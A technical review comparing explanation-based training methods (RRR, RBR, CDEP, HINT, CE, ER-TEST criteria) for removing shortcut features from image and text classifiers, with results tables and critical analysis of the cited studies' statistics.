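Two of the three datasets, DecoyMNIST and DecoyFMNIST, are the digit and clothing images from the timing test, with a planted grey square of 4 × 4 pixels in a random corner. Each has 60,000 training images, in which the square's shade reveals which of ten classes the image belongs to, and 10,000 test images, in which the shade is random. The small network from the timing test had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary layers.

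The third dataset, ISIC19, has about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, labelled benign or malignant. Its shortcut was already in the data, since many of the benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them. Here the researchers used a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They removed the images with patches from the test set.

Nobody gave feedback by hand during the experiments. In the main experiment, every training image came with a ready-made mask. The mask covered the shortcut for five of the techniques and the relevant part of the image, such as the digit, for HINT. CE added one copy of each image, with random values in place of the square.

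### Accuracy

The table gives accuracy on the test images in percent, with the standard deviation across the five runs.

| Technique | Digits | Clothing | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 0.5 | – |
| No correction | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 2.5 | 88.4 ± 0.5 |
| RRR | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 89.4 ± 0.4 | 88.1 ± 0.4 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 ± 0.7 | 78.6 ± 4.0 | 88.4 ± 0.5 |
| RBR | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 87.6 ± 0.8 | 80.3 ± 5.6 |
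| CDEP | 97.1 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 3.5 | 87.9 ± 0.5 |
| HINT (simplified) | 96.6 ± 0.4 | 58.2 ± 2.3 | 87.7 ± 0.5 |
| CE | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.8 | 87.5 ± 0.5 |

All six techniques end up within 2.5 points of each other on the digits, but they are spread over 31 points on clothing. There, RRR, CE and RBR recover nearly all of the performance lost to the shortcut, RRR-G and CDEP recover a little under two-thirds of it, and HINT recovers none.

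The comparison was slightly unfair to CE, which has no λ and so did not benefit from the search for the best value on the test images. RRR was the least sensitive to the choice of λ, while RBR, HINT and CDEP sometimes broke down during training.

On the skin images, no technique improved on the uncorrected network, and RBR made it much worse. It is hard to know how much improvement was possible, because the patches are part of the original photographs and there is no version of the dataset without them to train a reference network on.

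An average can also hide two changes that cancel out. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, trained a small network on similar skin images and reported accuracy separately for three groups. RRR raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on malignant ones from 79.6% to 63.2%. The average of the three groups barely moved, from 77.3% to 76.4%. The two groups probably moved in opposite directions because only benign lesions have patches, so a network that relies on patches treats a missing one as a sign of cancer. When it stops using patches, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more cancers. The malignant figure varied by 11 points between runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. If the same thing happened in VGG-16, the flat accuracy in the table would hide a change that matters a great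 deal to a clinic.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested the networks on a second test set that kept the benign images with patches. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% there, 4.6 points more than on the set without them, and they took this gap as a sign that it used the patches. RRR widened the gap to 6.1 points, and only RRR-G (3.9) and CDEP (4.4) narrowed it. But Heo and colleagues point out that the lesions with patches tend to appear at a smaller scale and may be easier to classify. If so, some gap would remain even in a network that ignored the patches.

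### The wrong-reason score

To measure the explanations themselves, Friedrich and colleagues introduced the wrong-reason score, or WR. It takes an attribution map, sets the negative values to zero and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. Any pixel above a threshold counts as active, and the threshold can be the average pixel value over all the maps in the test set. The score is then:

WR = active pixels inside the mask / all pixels inside the mask

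The mask covers the shortcut, so a lower WR is better. If 4 of the square's 16 pixels are active, WR is 25%. A pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the strongest pixel in the image, so a WR of 25% doesn't mean the square accounts for 25% of the prediction.

The researchers calculated WR with three explainers for every network. These are the scores in percent for clothing and skin:

| Technique | Clothing: input gradients | Clothing: GradCAM | Clothing: LIME | Skin: input gradients | Skin: GradCAM | Skin: LIME |
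|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| RRR-G | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| RBR | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| CDEP | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| HINT (simplified) | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| CE | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

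RRR's loss uses input gradients, and on clothing RRR has a perfect score under that explainer. RRR-G's loss uses GradCAM, and RRR-G has the best clothing score under GradCAM. The digits gave the same pattern, with RRR at 0.0% and RRR-G at 11.9% under input gradients, and RRR-G at 1.5% and RRR at 13.3% under GradCAM. A researcher could make either technique the winner by choosing the explainer. Researchers still test techniques with the explainer used in training. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), which trains classifiers on medical images, uses GradCAM both to guide the training and as the main measure of whether it worked.

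LIME gives a fairer comparison here because none of the five explanation losses uses it. For the clothing images, ranking the six techniques by WR under LIME gives the same order as ranking them by test accuracy. GradCAM gives a quite different order, with RRR-G first and CDEP last. This supports scoring a technique with an explainer that wasn't used to train it, though six techniques on one dataset are too few to establish that LIME is reliable.

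On the skin images, most of the scores fell even though accuracy did not rise. RRR-G had the lowest score under all three explainers. Its GradCAM score dropped from 35.2% to 0.9%, while its accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the techniques improved the explanations on all three datasets, but some scores rose, such as those for CDEP under LIME and CE under GradCAM on the skin images.

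Whether the networks stopped using the patches is a separate question. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed the explainers were correct, but there was reason to doubt this. In one example digit image, GradCAM did not highlight the square for the uncorrected network, although the drop in test accuracy shows that this network used it. RRR's digit network was as accurate as one trained on clean images, without squares, but its WR under LIME was still 32.1%. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers did not report the WR of the network trained on clean images.

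A more direct test is to remove the patch and see whether the predictions change. Heo and colleagues trained networks with two techniques that alter the marked pixels, then painted over the patches in the colour of the surrounding skin. Accuracy on those lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with one technique and from 98.5% to 81.6% with the other, so both networks had evidently kept relying on the patches. Nobody appears to have run this test on the six networks in the table.

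Correcting one wrong reason can also expose another. On one skin photograph, the GradCAM map of the RRR network highlighted the dark corners of the image, which are not a valid reason either. The HINT network's map looked better. Friedrich and colleagues consider the discovery useful because a person could mark the dark corners in the next round of feedback.

### Several explainers at once

If a technique mostly corrects the explanations from the explainer it trains on, an obvious remedy is to train on several explainers. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tried this on the same small network and the two decoy datasets by summing several explanation losses, each with its own λ. XIL stands for explanatory interactive learning, their name for the feedback loop.

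On the digits, combining RRR with RRR-G brought WR to 0.0% under input gradients and 3.1% under GradCAM, the two explainers the network trained on. Under LIME, WR was 29.6%, a small improvement on the 32.1% for RRR alone, and adding RBR as a third loss only lowered it to 27.9%. Accuracy with all three losses was 98.3%, slightly below RRR's 98.8%.

Adding HINT to the RRR penalty produced cleaner maps but worse predictions on the digits. WR under GradCAM fell to 5.3%, far below what either method achieved alone, but accuracy fell to 94.4%, compared with 98.8% for RRR alone and 96.6% for HINT alone. On clothing, the combination matched RRR's accuracy of 89.4%. Overall, training on several explainers improved the explanations with little or no gain in accuracy, and it requires more computing and more λ values to choose.

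### Meaningless, partial and scarce feedback

People make mistakes and leave things out when they give feedback, so Friedrich and colleagues also varied the masks. Their "arbitrary" feedback was a rectangle of 5 × 3 pixels in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the digit and the squares. This was a sanity check, because a mask with no useful information should leave accuracy unchanged. Their "incomplete" feedback was half of the correct mask. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the uncorrected network.

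| Technique | Digits: arbitrary | Digits: half | Digits: correct | Clothing: arbitrary | Clothing: half | Clothing: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| RBR | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| HINT (simplified) | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
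| CE | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

CDEP fails the sanity check because it gained 17.8 points on the digits from a meaningless mask, almost as much as from a correct one. Its 97.1% accuracy is therefore not evidence that it used the feedback. CDEP's accuracy also rose with empty masks, by 3.5 points on digits and 6.0 on clothing, but these gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

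The dataset may partly explain this. In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023) tested their own technique, which penalises strong responses inside the marked region at several layers of the network, on a similar version of the digits. Once the squares no longer matched the digits, it reached 97.9% with correct masks and 96.1% with random masks, compared with 81.9% for no correction. A good result on DecoyMNIST may therefore owe little to the quality of the feedback. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so perhaps a penalty in the wrong place can still weaken the filters that detect the square. On chest X-rays, however, random masks failed badly for two of three networks.

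RBR failed in the opposite direction. Meaningless masks lowered its accuracy on the digits by 22.1 points, with a standard deviation of 39.6, which suggests training collapsed in some runs and went fairly normally in others. On clothing, its accuracy was about 21%, not far from the 10% expected from guessing.

Friedrich and colleagues describe half masks as nearly as good as correct ones. That is true of most techniques on the digits, but on clothing RRR lost 7 points of its gain, RBR lost 13 and CE lost 26. CE lost this much because it randomises only half of the square when given a half mask. The other half keeps its original shade, so every added copy still reveals the label.

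HINT's results on clothing are odd because correct masks did nothing, while half masks added 21 points. The standard deviations were below 5 points in both cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that rewarding the right region wasn't enough to overcome the shortcut, but the half masks rewarded the right region too, and they worked. GradCAM's maps may be too coarse for this task. Clothes often extend to the edge of the picture, so a full mask may also reward cells of the map that respond to a square in the corner, and a half mask would reward fewer of them. Until someone tests this, HINT's 58.2% shouldn't count as evidence against rewards in general.

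Marking every training image is rarely practical, so the researchers also tried smaller numbers of masks. RRR needed only a few dozen to overcome the shortcut, while CE needed considerably more. The RRR result fits an earlier one from *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), which used digits with a square in all four corners. Feedback on 189 images, 0.4% of the training data, raised accuracy from 72.5% to 97.0%, compared with 98.7% without squares. CE's disadvantage may be partly due to the settings. If the test allowed only one copy per mask, as the main experiment did, more copies might have narrowed the gap.

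In practice, people usually notice a shortcut after a model has finished training. Friedrich and colleagues imitated this by training models without correction for 50 passes over the data before turning each technique on. The models recovered with four of the six techniques, but not with RBR or CDEP, even though RBR had the best accuracy on the digits when it was active from the start. With RRR, accuracy dropped sharply before recovering, which the researchers attributed to λ needing more tuning.

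### Is there really no best technique?

Friedrich and colleagues began with a "no free lunch" hypothesis, that no single technique is best and that a change that helps by one criterion hurts by another. They consider it confirmed. It is in a weak sense, since no technique came first by every criterion. But that would be true even if one technique were best at everything except training speed, and RRR comes close to that. Its accuracy was the highest or within 0.3 points of the highest on all three datasets. It gained the most from half masks, was little affected by meaningless ones and needed few masks. Its main drawback was its long training time. The clearest trade-off is with CE, which was nearly as accurate with complete masks and trained much faster, but needs more masks and more careful ones.

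The experiments are less informative about why the techniques differ. RRR and RRR-G used the same masks and the same kind of penalty, so the 11-point gap between them on clothing probably comes from their different explainers, apart from any effect of tuning. HINT and RRR-G share an explainer, but HINT received masks of the garment and RRR-G received masks of the square. The 20-point gap between them could therefore come from rewarding instead of penalising, or from the different masks.

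The same problem affects the skin results. Between the decoy images and ISIC19, the network changed from a small network to VGG-16, the shortcut changed from artificial to natural, and the number of classes fell from ten to two. If a technique works on clothing and not on skin, any of these changes could be the cause.

Zhang and colleagues varied the network but kept the images the same. They added letters to chest X-rays of children, "ABC" for healthy and "XYZ" for pneumonia, then tested with the letters swapped. They compared RRR and RBR because both had done well in the earlier benchmark. The scores are F-scores, where 1 is perfect.

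| Training | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays without letters | 0.913 | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| No correction | 0.717 | 0.711 | 0.426 |
| RRR | 0.928 | 0.891 | 0.429 |
| RBR | 0.825 | 0.923 | 0.922 |

With the same images and masks, RRR is clearly better on VGG-16 and RBR on DenseNet-121. This supports "no free lunch" more strongly than anything in the original benchmark, although tuning again complicates the comparison. For DenseNet-121, tuning set RRR's λ to 0.0000001, compared with 0.001 for the other two networks. A penalty that weak has practically no effect, which would explain why the result is the same as with no correction. On grading arthritis in knee X-rays, both techniques left all three networks with more than twice the error of networks trained on clean images.

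Heo and colleagues had found all the methods about equally good on the original digits, so they changed the shortcut instead, making the decoy as large as the digit and placing the two side by side in random order. An uncorrected network then reached 15.1% accuracy, RRR 72.5% and CDEP 14.5%. The gap between RRR and CDEP was 58 points, up from 1.7 on the original digits. Combining RRR with training on the most harmful changes to the decoy raised accuracy to 96.9%.

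The original digits are still in use. *Learning to Look* (2025) compares its technique with others, including RRR and CDEP, on DecoyMNIST. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) uses the slightly more realistic DecoyDERM, which puts a coloured patch in the corner of medical images. Steinmann and colleagues list harder datasets, including CLEVR-Hans, where the shortcut is a property of an object, such as its colour. A mask can't separate an object's colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

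## Text classifiers: the best setting changes with the task

Words are easier to mark than pixels because text is already divided into units, so nobody has to draw an outline. That makes text a good place to compare explainers and loss formulas. In *ER-TEST*, the broadest such comparison, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained one network with 18 combinations of explainer and formula. The best combination for one task was among the worst for another.

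These experiments are dated. They used only BigBird-Base, a BERT-like model for long texts that is tiny by today's standards. Later studies repeated parts of the work with more training runs and found much smaller gains.

The two main tasks were sentiment analysis (deciding whether a review is positive or negative) and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). In an inference example that Hartmann and Sonntag reprint, a blond child is kneeling on a couch in the first sentence, and the child has brown hair in the second. The answer is "contradiction", and the human rationale is the words "blond" and "brown".

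Joshi and colleagues used three explainers. Input-times-gradient multiplies the numbers that represent a word by their gradients. The attention explainer uses the weight that the network's last layer gives to each word. UNIREX trains a model to score each word.

### Six alignment criteria

An alignment criterion is a formula that compares the attribution scores with the human mask and returns a single number, the explanation loss. RRR's formula penalised only influence from irrelevant parts of the input. The six criteria in ER-TEST also penalise low scores on the relevant words, which Ross and colleagues had decided not to do in RRR.

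Suppose a reviewer writes "a dull plodding film" and a person marks "dull" and "plodding" as relevant. The mask is (0, 1, 1, 0), where 1 means relevant. Suppose the explainer scores the four words 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Criterion | What it computes | Loss here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | average gap between score and mask | 0.275 |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | average squared gap | 0.138 |
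| Huber loss | half the squared error for gaps below 1, a straight line above | 0.069 |
| Binary cross-entropy | sum of −log(score) over relevant words, divided by text length | 0.327 |
| KL divergence | average of mask × log(mask/score) | 0.327 |
| Order loss | sum of (score/top − 1)² over relevant words that score below "top", the highest-scoring irrelevant word | 0 |

The order loss is zero because both marked words score higher than "film", although "plodding" only just does. If the score for "plodding" fell to 0.1, the order loss would rise to (0.1/0.2 − 1)², or 0.25. With the other criteria, the loss stays above zero until every relevant word scores 1.

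Two of these criteria, squared error and Huber loss, differ only by a constant factor here. Joshi and colleagues kept all scores between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1, and the Huber loss is always half the squared error. Because they also set the feedback strength λ to 1 throughout, switching from squared error to Huber loss was the same as halving λ. With UNIREX, that switch came with a rise from 82.5% to 88.7% on one set of film reviews, which must be due to the weaker feedback or to chance.

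The paper's printed formulas for cross-entropy and KL divergence are identical for any yes-or-no mask, but with input-times-gradient their results differed by seven points on unfamiliar inference data. The code therefore probably didn't follow the printed formulas. It may, for example, have used the usual form of cross-entropy, which also penalises high scores on irrelevant words.

### Three kinds of out-of-distribution test

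Joshi and colleagues tested each model in three ways. The simplest used a dataset the model had not been trained on. They trained the sentiment models on SST, a set of short film reviews, and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and a set of long film reviews. They trained the inference models on e-SNLI and tested them on MNLI, which draws on more varied writing.

A contrast set consists of test examples that people have edited to change their meaning, for instance by turning "big dog" into "small dog". The main score is consistency, the share of examples for which the model gets the original and every edited version right. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to score poorly, because the edit changes the answer but leaves the shortcut in place.

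Each functional test uses sentences written from templates to check one ability. Some tests check that a typo or a different place name does not change the prediction, and others check that a negation does. The sentences are less realistic, but a failure is easier to interpret.

### The reversal

The table shows some of the results on seen and unseen datasets, with the standard deviation over three runs. Review scores are accuracy in percent, and inference scores are F1, averaged over the classes and multiplied by 100.

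| Explainer and criterion | Short film reviews (seen) | Long film reviews (unseen) | e-SNLI (seen) | MNLI (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, MAE | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Input-times-gradient, order | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |
| Attention, MAE | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
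| Attention, order | 94.9 ± 0.4 | 95.5 ± 0.7 | 76.8 ± 0.1 | 50.7 ± 2.6 |
| UNIREX, MAE | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 73.3 ± 1.2 | 44.2 ± 0.9 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 74.7 ± 14.5 | 69.1 ± 1.6 | 40.9 ± 1.2 |

Combining input-times-gradient with the order loss raised F1 on MNLI from 46.15 to 55.26, the best result of all 18 combinations. The same combination lowered accuracy on the long film reviews from 89.83% to 84.50%, while MAE raised it to 95.50%.

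The better explainer also depended on the task. On the long film reviews, attention beat input-times-gradient under all six criteria, by 4.7 points on average. On MNLI, input-times-gradient won under five of the six, by 2.6 points on average. This is better evidence of a real reversal than the order loss result, because it recurs across separately trained models.

Joshi and colleagues write that in-distribution scores were about the same for every combination. This is true for sentiment, where accuracy on the short, in-distribution reviews ranged only from 93.8% to 94.9%. Accuracy on the long reviews ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%, and the correlation between the two was a weak 0.36. The claim is wrong for inference, where in-distribution scores, measured on e-SNLI, spanned ten points and had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on MNLI. A developer could have picked a good combination for inference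 from in-distribution scores alone, but not for sentiment, where every model was already close to the ceiling on the short reviews.

Two smaller experiments, both using input-times-gradient, found the same pattern in named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and hate speech detection. The "false-alarm gap" measures how much a model's false-alarm rate varies across posts that mention different social groups, and lower is better.

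| Unseen data | No explanation loss | MAE | Order loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities, accuracy | 20.8 ± 0.4 | 21.7 ± 0.3 | 19.1 ± 1.8 |
| Hate speech on Gab, accuracy | 89.4 ± 1.0 | 88.1 ± 1.7 | 92.8 ± 0.5 |
| Hate speech on Gab, false-alarm gap | 1.09 ± 0.12 | 1.43 ± 0.24 | 0.59 ± 0.25 |

The feedback itself plausibly explains the hate speech result. It was a list of group names, such as "Muslim" and "gay", that a model should ignore, and the mask marked every other word as relevant. MAE therefore pushed the scores of words like "the" and "of" towards 1, though nobody had called them good evidence of hate. The order loss only required these words to score above the group names, which is much closer to what the people who wrote the list meant. So the best criterion may depend as much on what the feedback specifies as on the task.

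The ranking differs on the other two kinds of test. On contrast sets for inference, the order loss with input-times-gradient had a consistency of 16.2%, slightly below the 16.8% with no explanation loss, so its nine-point gain on MNLI did not carry over. In the functional tests, the order loss was the best criterion for input-times-gradient, even on sentiment, where it had done worst on the unseen reviews.

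### How much could be chance

Each average comes from three seeds, and the standard deviations are often as large as the effects. The 5.3-point drop on long film reviews has a standard error of about 7 points, so the order loss could easily have no effect there. Even the 11-point gap between the order loss and MAE has a standard error of about 6 points. The order loss also scored below the baseline on the Amazon and Yelp reviews, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the tests used the same three trained models and one bad run would lower every score.

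The nine-point gain on MNLI is better supported, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. Joshi and colleagues tested whether each combination beat the model with no explanation loss, at the usual 5% level. That makes 108 tests for the seen and unseen datasets alone, and about five of them would be significant even if the explanation loss had no effect. The gain on MNLI is significant as a single test but would not be after a strict correction for 108 tests. None of the tests compared one criterion with another, although that comparison was the purpose of the experiment.

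The MNLI figures are also questionable. Six of the averages, including 46.15 and 55.26, appear again with identical standard deviations in the results for the inference contrast sets, where they are accuracies on the unedited examples of a different test. F1 on one dataset and accuracy on another are very unlikely to match to two decimals in six cases, so one of the columns probably contains a copying error.

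### Later runs with more seeds

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) ran the closest replication in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a BigBird model on the same short film reviews with the MAE criterion, but ran every setting with 15 seeds. The table shows the gain, in points, over training without an explanation loss, measured by accuracy in the earlier study and F1 in the later one.

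| Explainer and test data | Joshi and colleagues, 3 seeds | Ferreira and colleagues, 15 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, long film reviews | +6.3 | +2.1 |
| Input-times-gradient, long film reviews | +5.7 | +0.1 |
| Attention, Yelp | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Input-times-gradient, Yelp | +2.5 | +0.3 |

Most of the gain disappeared, but attention still outperformed input-times-gradient on both datasets, which fits the earlier ranking of the explainers. Ferreira and colleagues found that a few very poor runs lowered the average when models were trained without an explanation loss, and that adding the loss made such runs rarer. With only three seeds, one poor baseline run can make any technique look good.

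They also checked whether the models had come to rely on the words in the human rationales. Training on attention raised the agreement between attention and the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6 on a 100-point scale. But when measured with DecompX, an explainer that follows each word's contribution through all the layers, agreement barely changed, from 57.5 to 57.8. Training had mainly changed the top layer, the only part of the network the explanation loss measured.

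Ferreira and colleagues then forced the explanation loss down to nearly its lowest possible value, using attention combined across all layers. This time agreement under DecompX rose to 81.3, but F1 on the long film reviews fell to 89.6, below the 91.0 of models trained without any rationales. With input-times-gradient, F1 fell to 75.8. The models that depended more on the marked words did worse on new data, so the small gains from ordinary training probably have some other cause, such as steadier training. The study did not include the inference task, where the evidence still comes from three seeds.

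*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains attention on rationales to detect offensive and hateful posts, with a method called SRA. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared SRA with MRP, which trains a network on partly hidden rationales before teaching it the labels. They used several loss functions and hate speech data in English and Portuguese, and neither method was better on every measure. They ran the comparison with a single fixed seed, so small differences in their results mean little.

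Their most useful result comes from replacing the human rationales with randomly chosen words. On the English data, SRA's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.9%, but a common measure of overlap with the human rationales rose slightly, from 0.539 to 0.557. On the Portuguese data, accuracy stayed at 90.4%, while the overlap fell from 0.716 to 0.373. As with the meaningless masks on digit images, a model can sometimes score well without good feedback.

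### Word lists instead of marked examples

Marking words in thousands of reviews is tedious, so Joshi and colleagues tried generating rationales from word lists. They merged two published lists of sentiment words and phrases, about 170,000 entries in all, and marked every listed word as relevant wherever it occurred. At least one listed word appeared in 93% of the training reviews.

With input-times-gradient and MAE, the list did as well as rationales for individual reviews. Accuracy on the long film reviews was 95.8% with the list and 95.5% with individual rationales, and accuracy on Amazon reviews was 92.0% with either. The list did worse in the functional tests, where only one of the six combinations that used it beat training without an explanation loss.

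The similarity is less surprising because Ferreira and colleagues, who used the same reviews, obtained their individual rationales with an automatic rule from earlier research, rather than having someone read each review and mark the reasons for its label. Sentiment also suits a word list unusually well, because "dull" counts against a film in nearly any review. In the inference example, "brown" matters only because the other sentence contains "blond", a relationship that no word list could capture.

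Joshi and colleagues also tried giving rationales for only some of the reviews. When they chose the 5% of reviews (about 350) whose highest attribution score from the original model was lowest, accuracy on the long film reviews was 96.5%, slightly better than with all the rationales. With randomly chosen reviews, accuracy was 92.4% at 5%, 86.2% at 15% and 89.8% at 50%. Tripling the feedback from 5% to 15% should not lower accuracy by six points, and the most likely explanation is again the small number of seeds.

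### Thirty minutes of rationales against a day of labels

A team with a fixed budget could buy more labels instead of rationales. To compare the two options, Joshi and colleagues timed 178 Mechanical Turk workers on 200 short film reviews, with three workers per review. A label took 141 seconds on average. A rationale took 110 seconds when the worker already knew the correct label. Giving both took 263 seconds, close to the doubling of labeling time that annotators had reported in 2007.

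The researchers calculated how many examples people could annotate in a given time, such as 24 or 48 hours, then drew that many from existing data instead of having anyone work for that long. Every model started with 1,000 labelled reviews. The researchers concluded that 16 rationales, or 30 minutes of annotation, gave about the same performance on average as 615 labels, or 24 hours of annotation.

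The contrast set results help interpret that comparison. The table gives the percentage consistency on IMDb film reviews, with the number of annotations in brackets.

| Extra time | Labels only | Rationales only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 ± 6.8 | 71.8 ± 6.8 | 71.8 ± 6.8 |
| 30 minutes | 68.7 ± 9.2 (13) | 72.2 ± 4.4 (16) | 65.2 ± 16.9 (7) |
| 5 hours | 71.6 ± 3.0 (128) | 72.4 ± 4.6 (163) | 74.5 ± 5.0 (68) |
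| 24 hours | 71.6 ± 8.8 (615) | 73.4 ± 5.4 (783) | 70.7 ± 11.9 (328) |
| 48 hours | 77.1 ± 1.5 (1,229) | 73.4 ± 5.4 (1,556) | 78.7 ± 1.1 (657) |

Thirty minutes of rationales, 24 hours of labels and no extra annotation all gave similar results in this study. It therefore offers little support for the idea that a few rationales can replace hundreds of labels. At 48 hours, labels did better than rationales, and labels with rationales did best.

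The 48-hour figure for rationales cannot be right, because the paper lists 1,556 rationales when workers had only the original 1,000 reviews to explain. At 110 seconds each, they would finish those in under 31 hours. The results for 24 and 48 hours are also identical to two decimals, including the standard deviations, so they probably come from the same models. The study therefore has no usable result for rationales beyond 24 hours.

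The timings also seem high. Over two minutes is a long time to decide whether a short review is positive, and the average may include reading the instructions or taking breaks. If a practised annotator needs 15 seconds per label, 24 hours would produce 5,760 labels instead of 615, which would change the comparison considerably.

### When a model can learn from an explanation

Rationales can only help if they contain information the model would not have learned from the labels. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, examined this with mostly written explanations of individual examples. A developer can use an explanation as a target that the model learns to produce, as an input that it reads, or as a prior that constrains what it learns, as the explanation losses above do.

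Hase and Bansal thought explanations were most promising as model inputs, and built an artificial task to test this. Each example was a list of 20 numbers, and its label depended on whether one particular number occurred more often than another, such as whether there were more 80s than 40s. The pair to count varied between examples, and the explanation named the candidate pairs. After 5,000 training examples, a RoBERTa model without explanations was right about 62% of the time, while a model that could look up explanations from earlier examples was right more than 98% of the time. Even with ten times as many examples, the model without explanations reached only 87%.

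The advantage did not carry over to real data. On e-SNLI and two datasets about relations between people, places or things in a sentence, the method's largest gain was 0.63 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. By comparison, doubling the training examples on one of the relation datasets, from 5,000 to 10,000, added 1.28 points.

They propose six conditions for success and suspect that the real datasets fail at least one:

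- The explanation gives the model information that it cannot easily infer from the example.
- Some simple feature links each new example to the right explanations.
- Explanations of old examples also apply to new ones.
- The model can work out what an explanation means.
- The classifier is reasonably good before the look-up system starts to learn from it.
- The look-up system is reasonably good before the classifier starts to learn from it.

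The fourth condition matters most for removing shortcuts. In one experiment, a wrong pair of numbers always agreed with the right pair during training, as a shortcut agrees with the label. Hase and Bansal gave the model the right pair as its explanation, but accuracy was only about 75% on test data where the pairs could disagree, roughly what a model would get by using both. Training hadn't taught the model that the extra numbers showed which pair to count. An explanation loss avoids this problem because the developer's formula defines what a mark means, but the network can still satisfy the formula in its top layer and keep using the shortcut.

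Using explanations as training targets has also had poor results. Hase and Bansal found no gain in task performance in the earlier studies that trained models to write explanations. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) found that, across 504 configurations, language models made worse predictions when trained to write a rationale before the answer, though the same rationales helped when used as examples in the prompt.

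### Why published gains do not add up to a ranking

A large table in Hartmann and Sonntag's survey covers studies that trained text models on human explanations. It shows whether each study's result rose, fell or changed by less than 1% compared with a model without explanations. Most results rose, but they cannot be ranked because the studies used different models and had different aims. The 15 debugging studies could not be pooled for the same reason.

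The survey's two direct comparisons give little evidence about which technique works best. Pruthi and colleagues found that multi-task learning, which also trains the model to predict which words people marked, needed more examples than an explanation loss and did slightly worse. Stacey and colleagues got similar results from marked words and written explanations, but they used e-SNLI, whose annotators had been encouraged to include the marked words in their written explanations, so the two kinds of feedback may have contained much the same information.

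e-SNLI also shows how misleading it can be to compare gains across papers. The best combination in ER-TEST raised F1 there from 76.2 to 79.1. Hase and Bansal's RoBERTa model reached 84.8% accuracy on the same dataset with 5,000 labelled examples and no explanations, and 91.1% with all of them. The measures differ, but e-SNLI's three classes are about equal in size, so F1 and accuracy should be close. Going by the gains, ER-TEST had the more successful technique, at nearly three points against the 0.35 that Hase and Bansal got from explanations with the full training data. Yet its best model was still well behind their model that had seen no explanations at all.

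## Photographs and graphs: whether the architecture matters

The main experiments on text used BERT-like models, so they don't show whether the best technique depends on the architecture, the way a network's layers are built and connected. The chest X-ray results suggested it might, since RRR did best on one network and RBR on another. Two studies deliberately varied the architecture, one with photographs and one with graphs, which are sets of linked nodes, such as a molecule's atoms joined by bonds.

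### Three ways architecture can matter

Some techniques can't be applied to some architectures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explainers on a convolutional network and seven vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them through attention. Two of the 13 worked on only one of the eight networks. More often, developers can apply a technique only after changing it. *Learning from the Right Regions*, the chest X-ray study that trains with GradCAM, used one convolutional network and three transformers. The study trained the convolutional network through the full GradCAM calculation but treated part of it as fixed for the transformers. The share of the heat map inside the radiologists' boxes rose on all four networks, from 5–14% to 40–63%, while F1 changed by between −1.4 and +3.7 points. Each result comes from a single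 run, and the differences between networks could be due to the altered technique.

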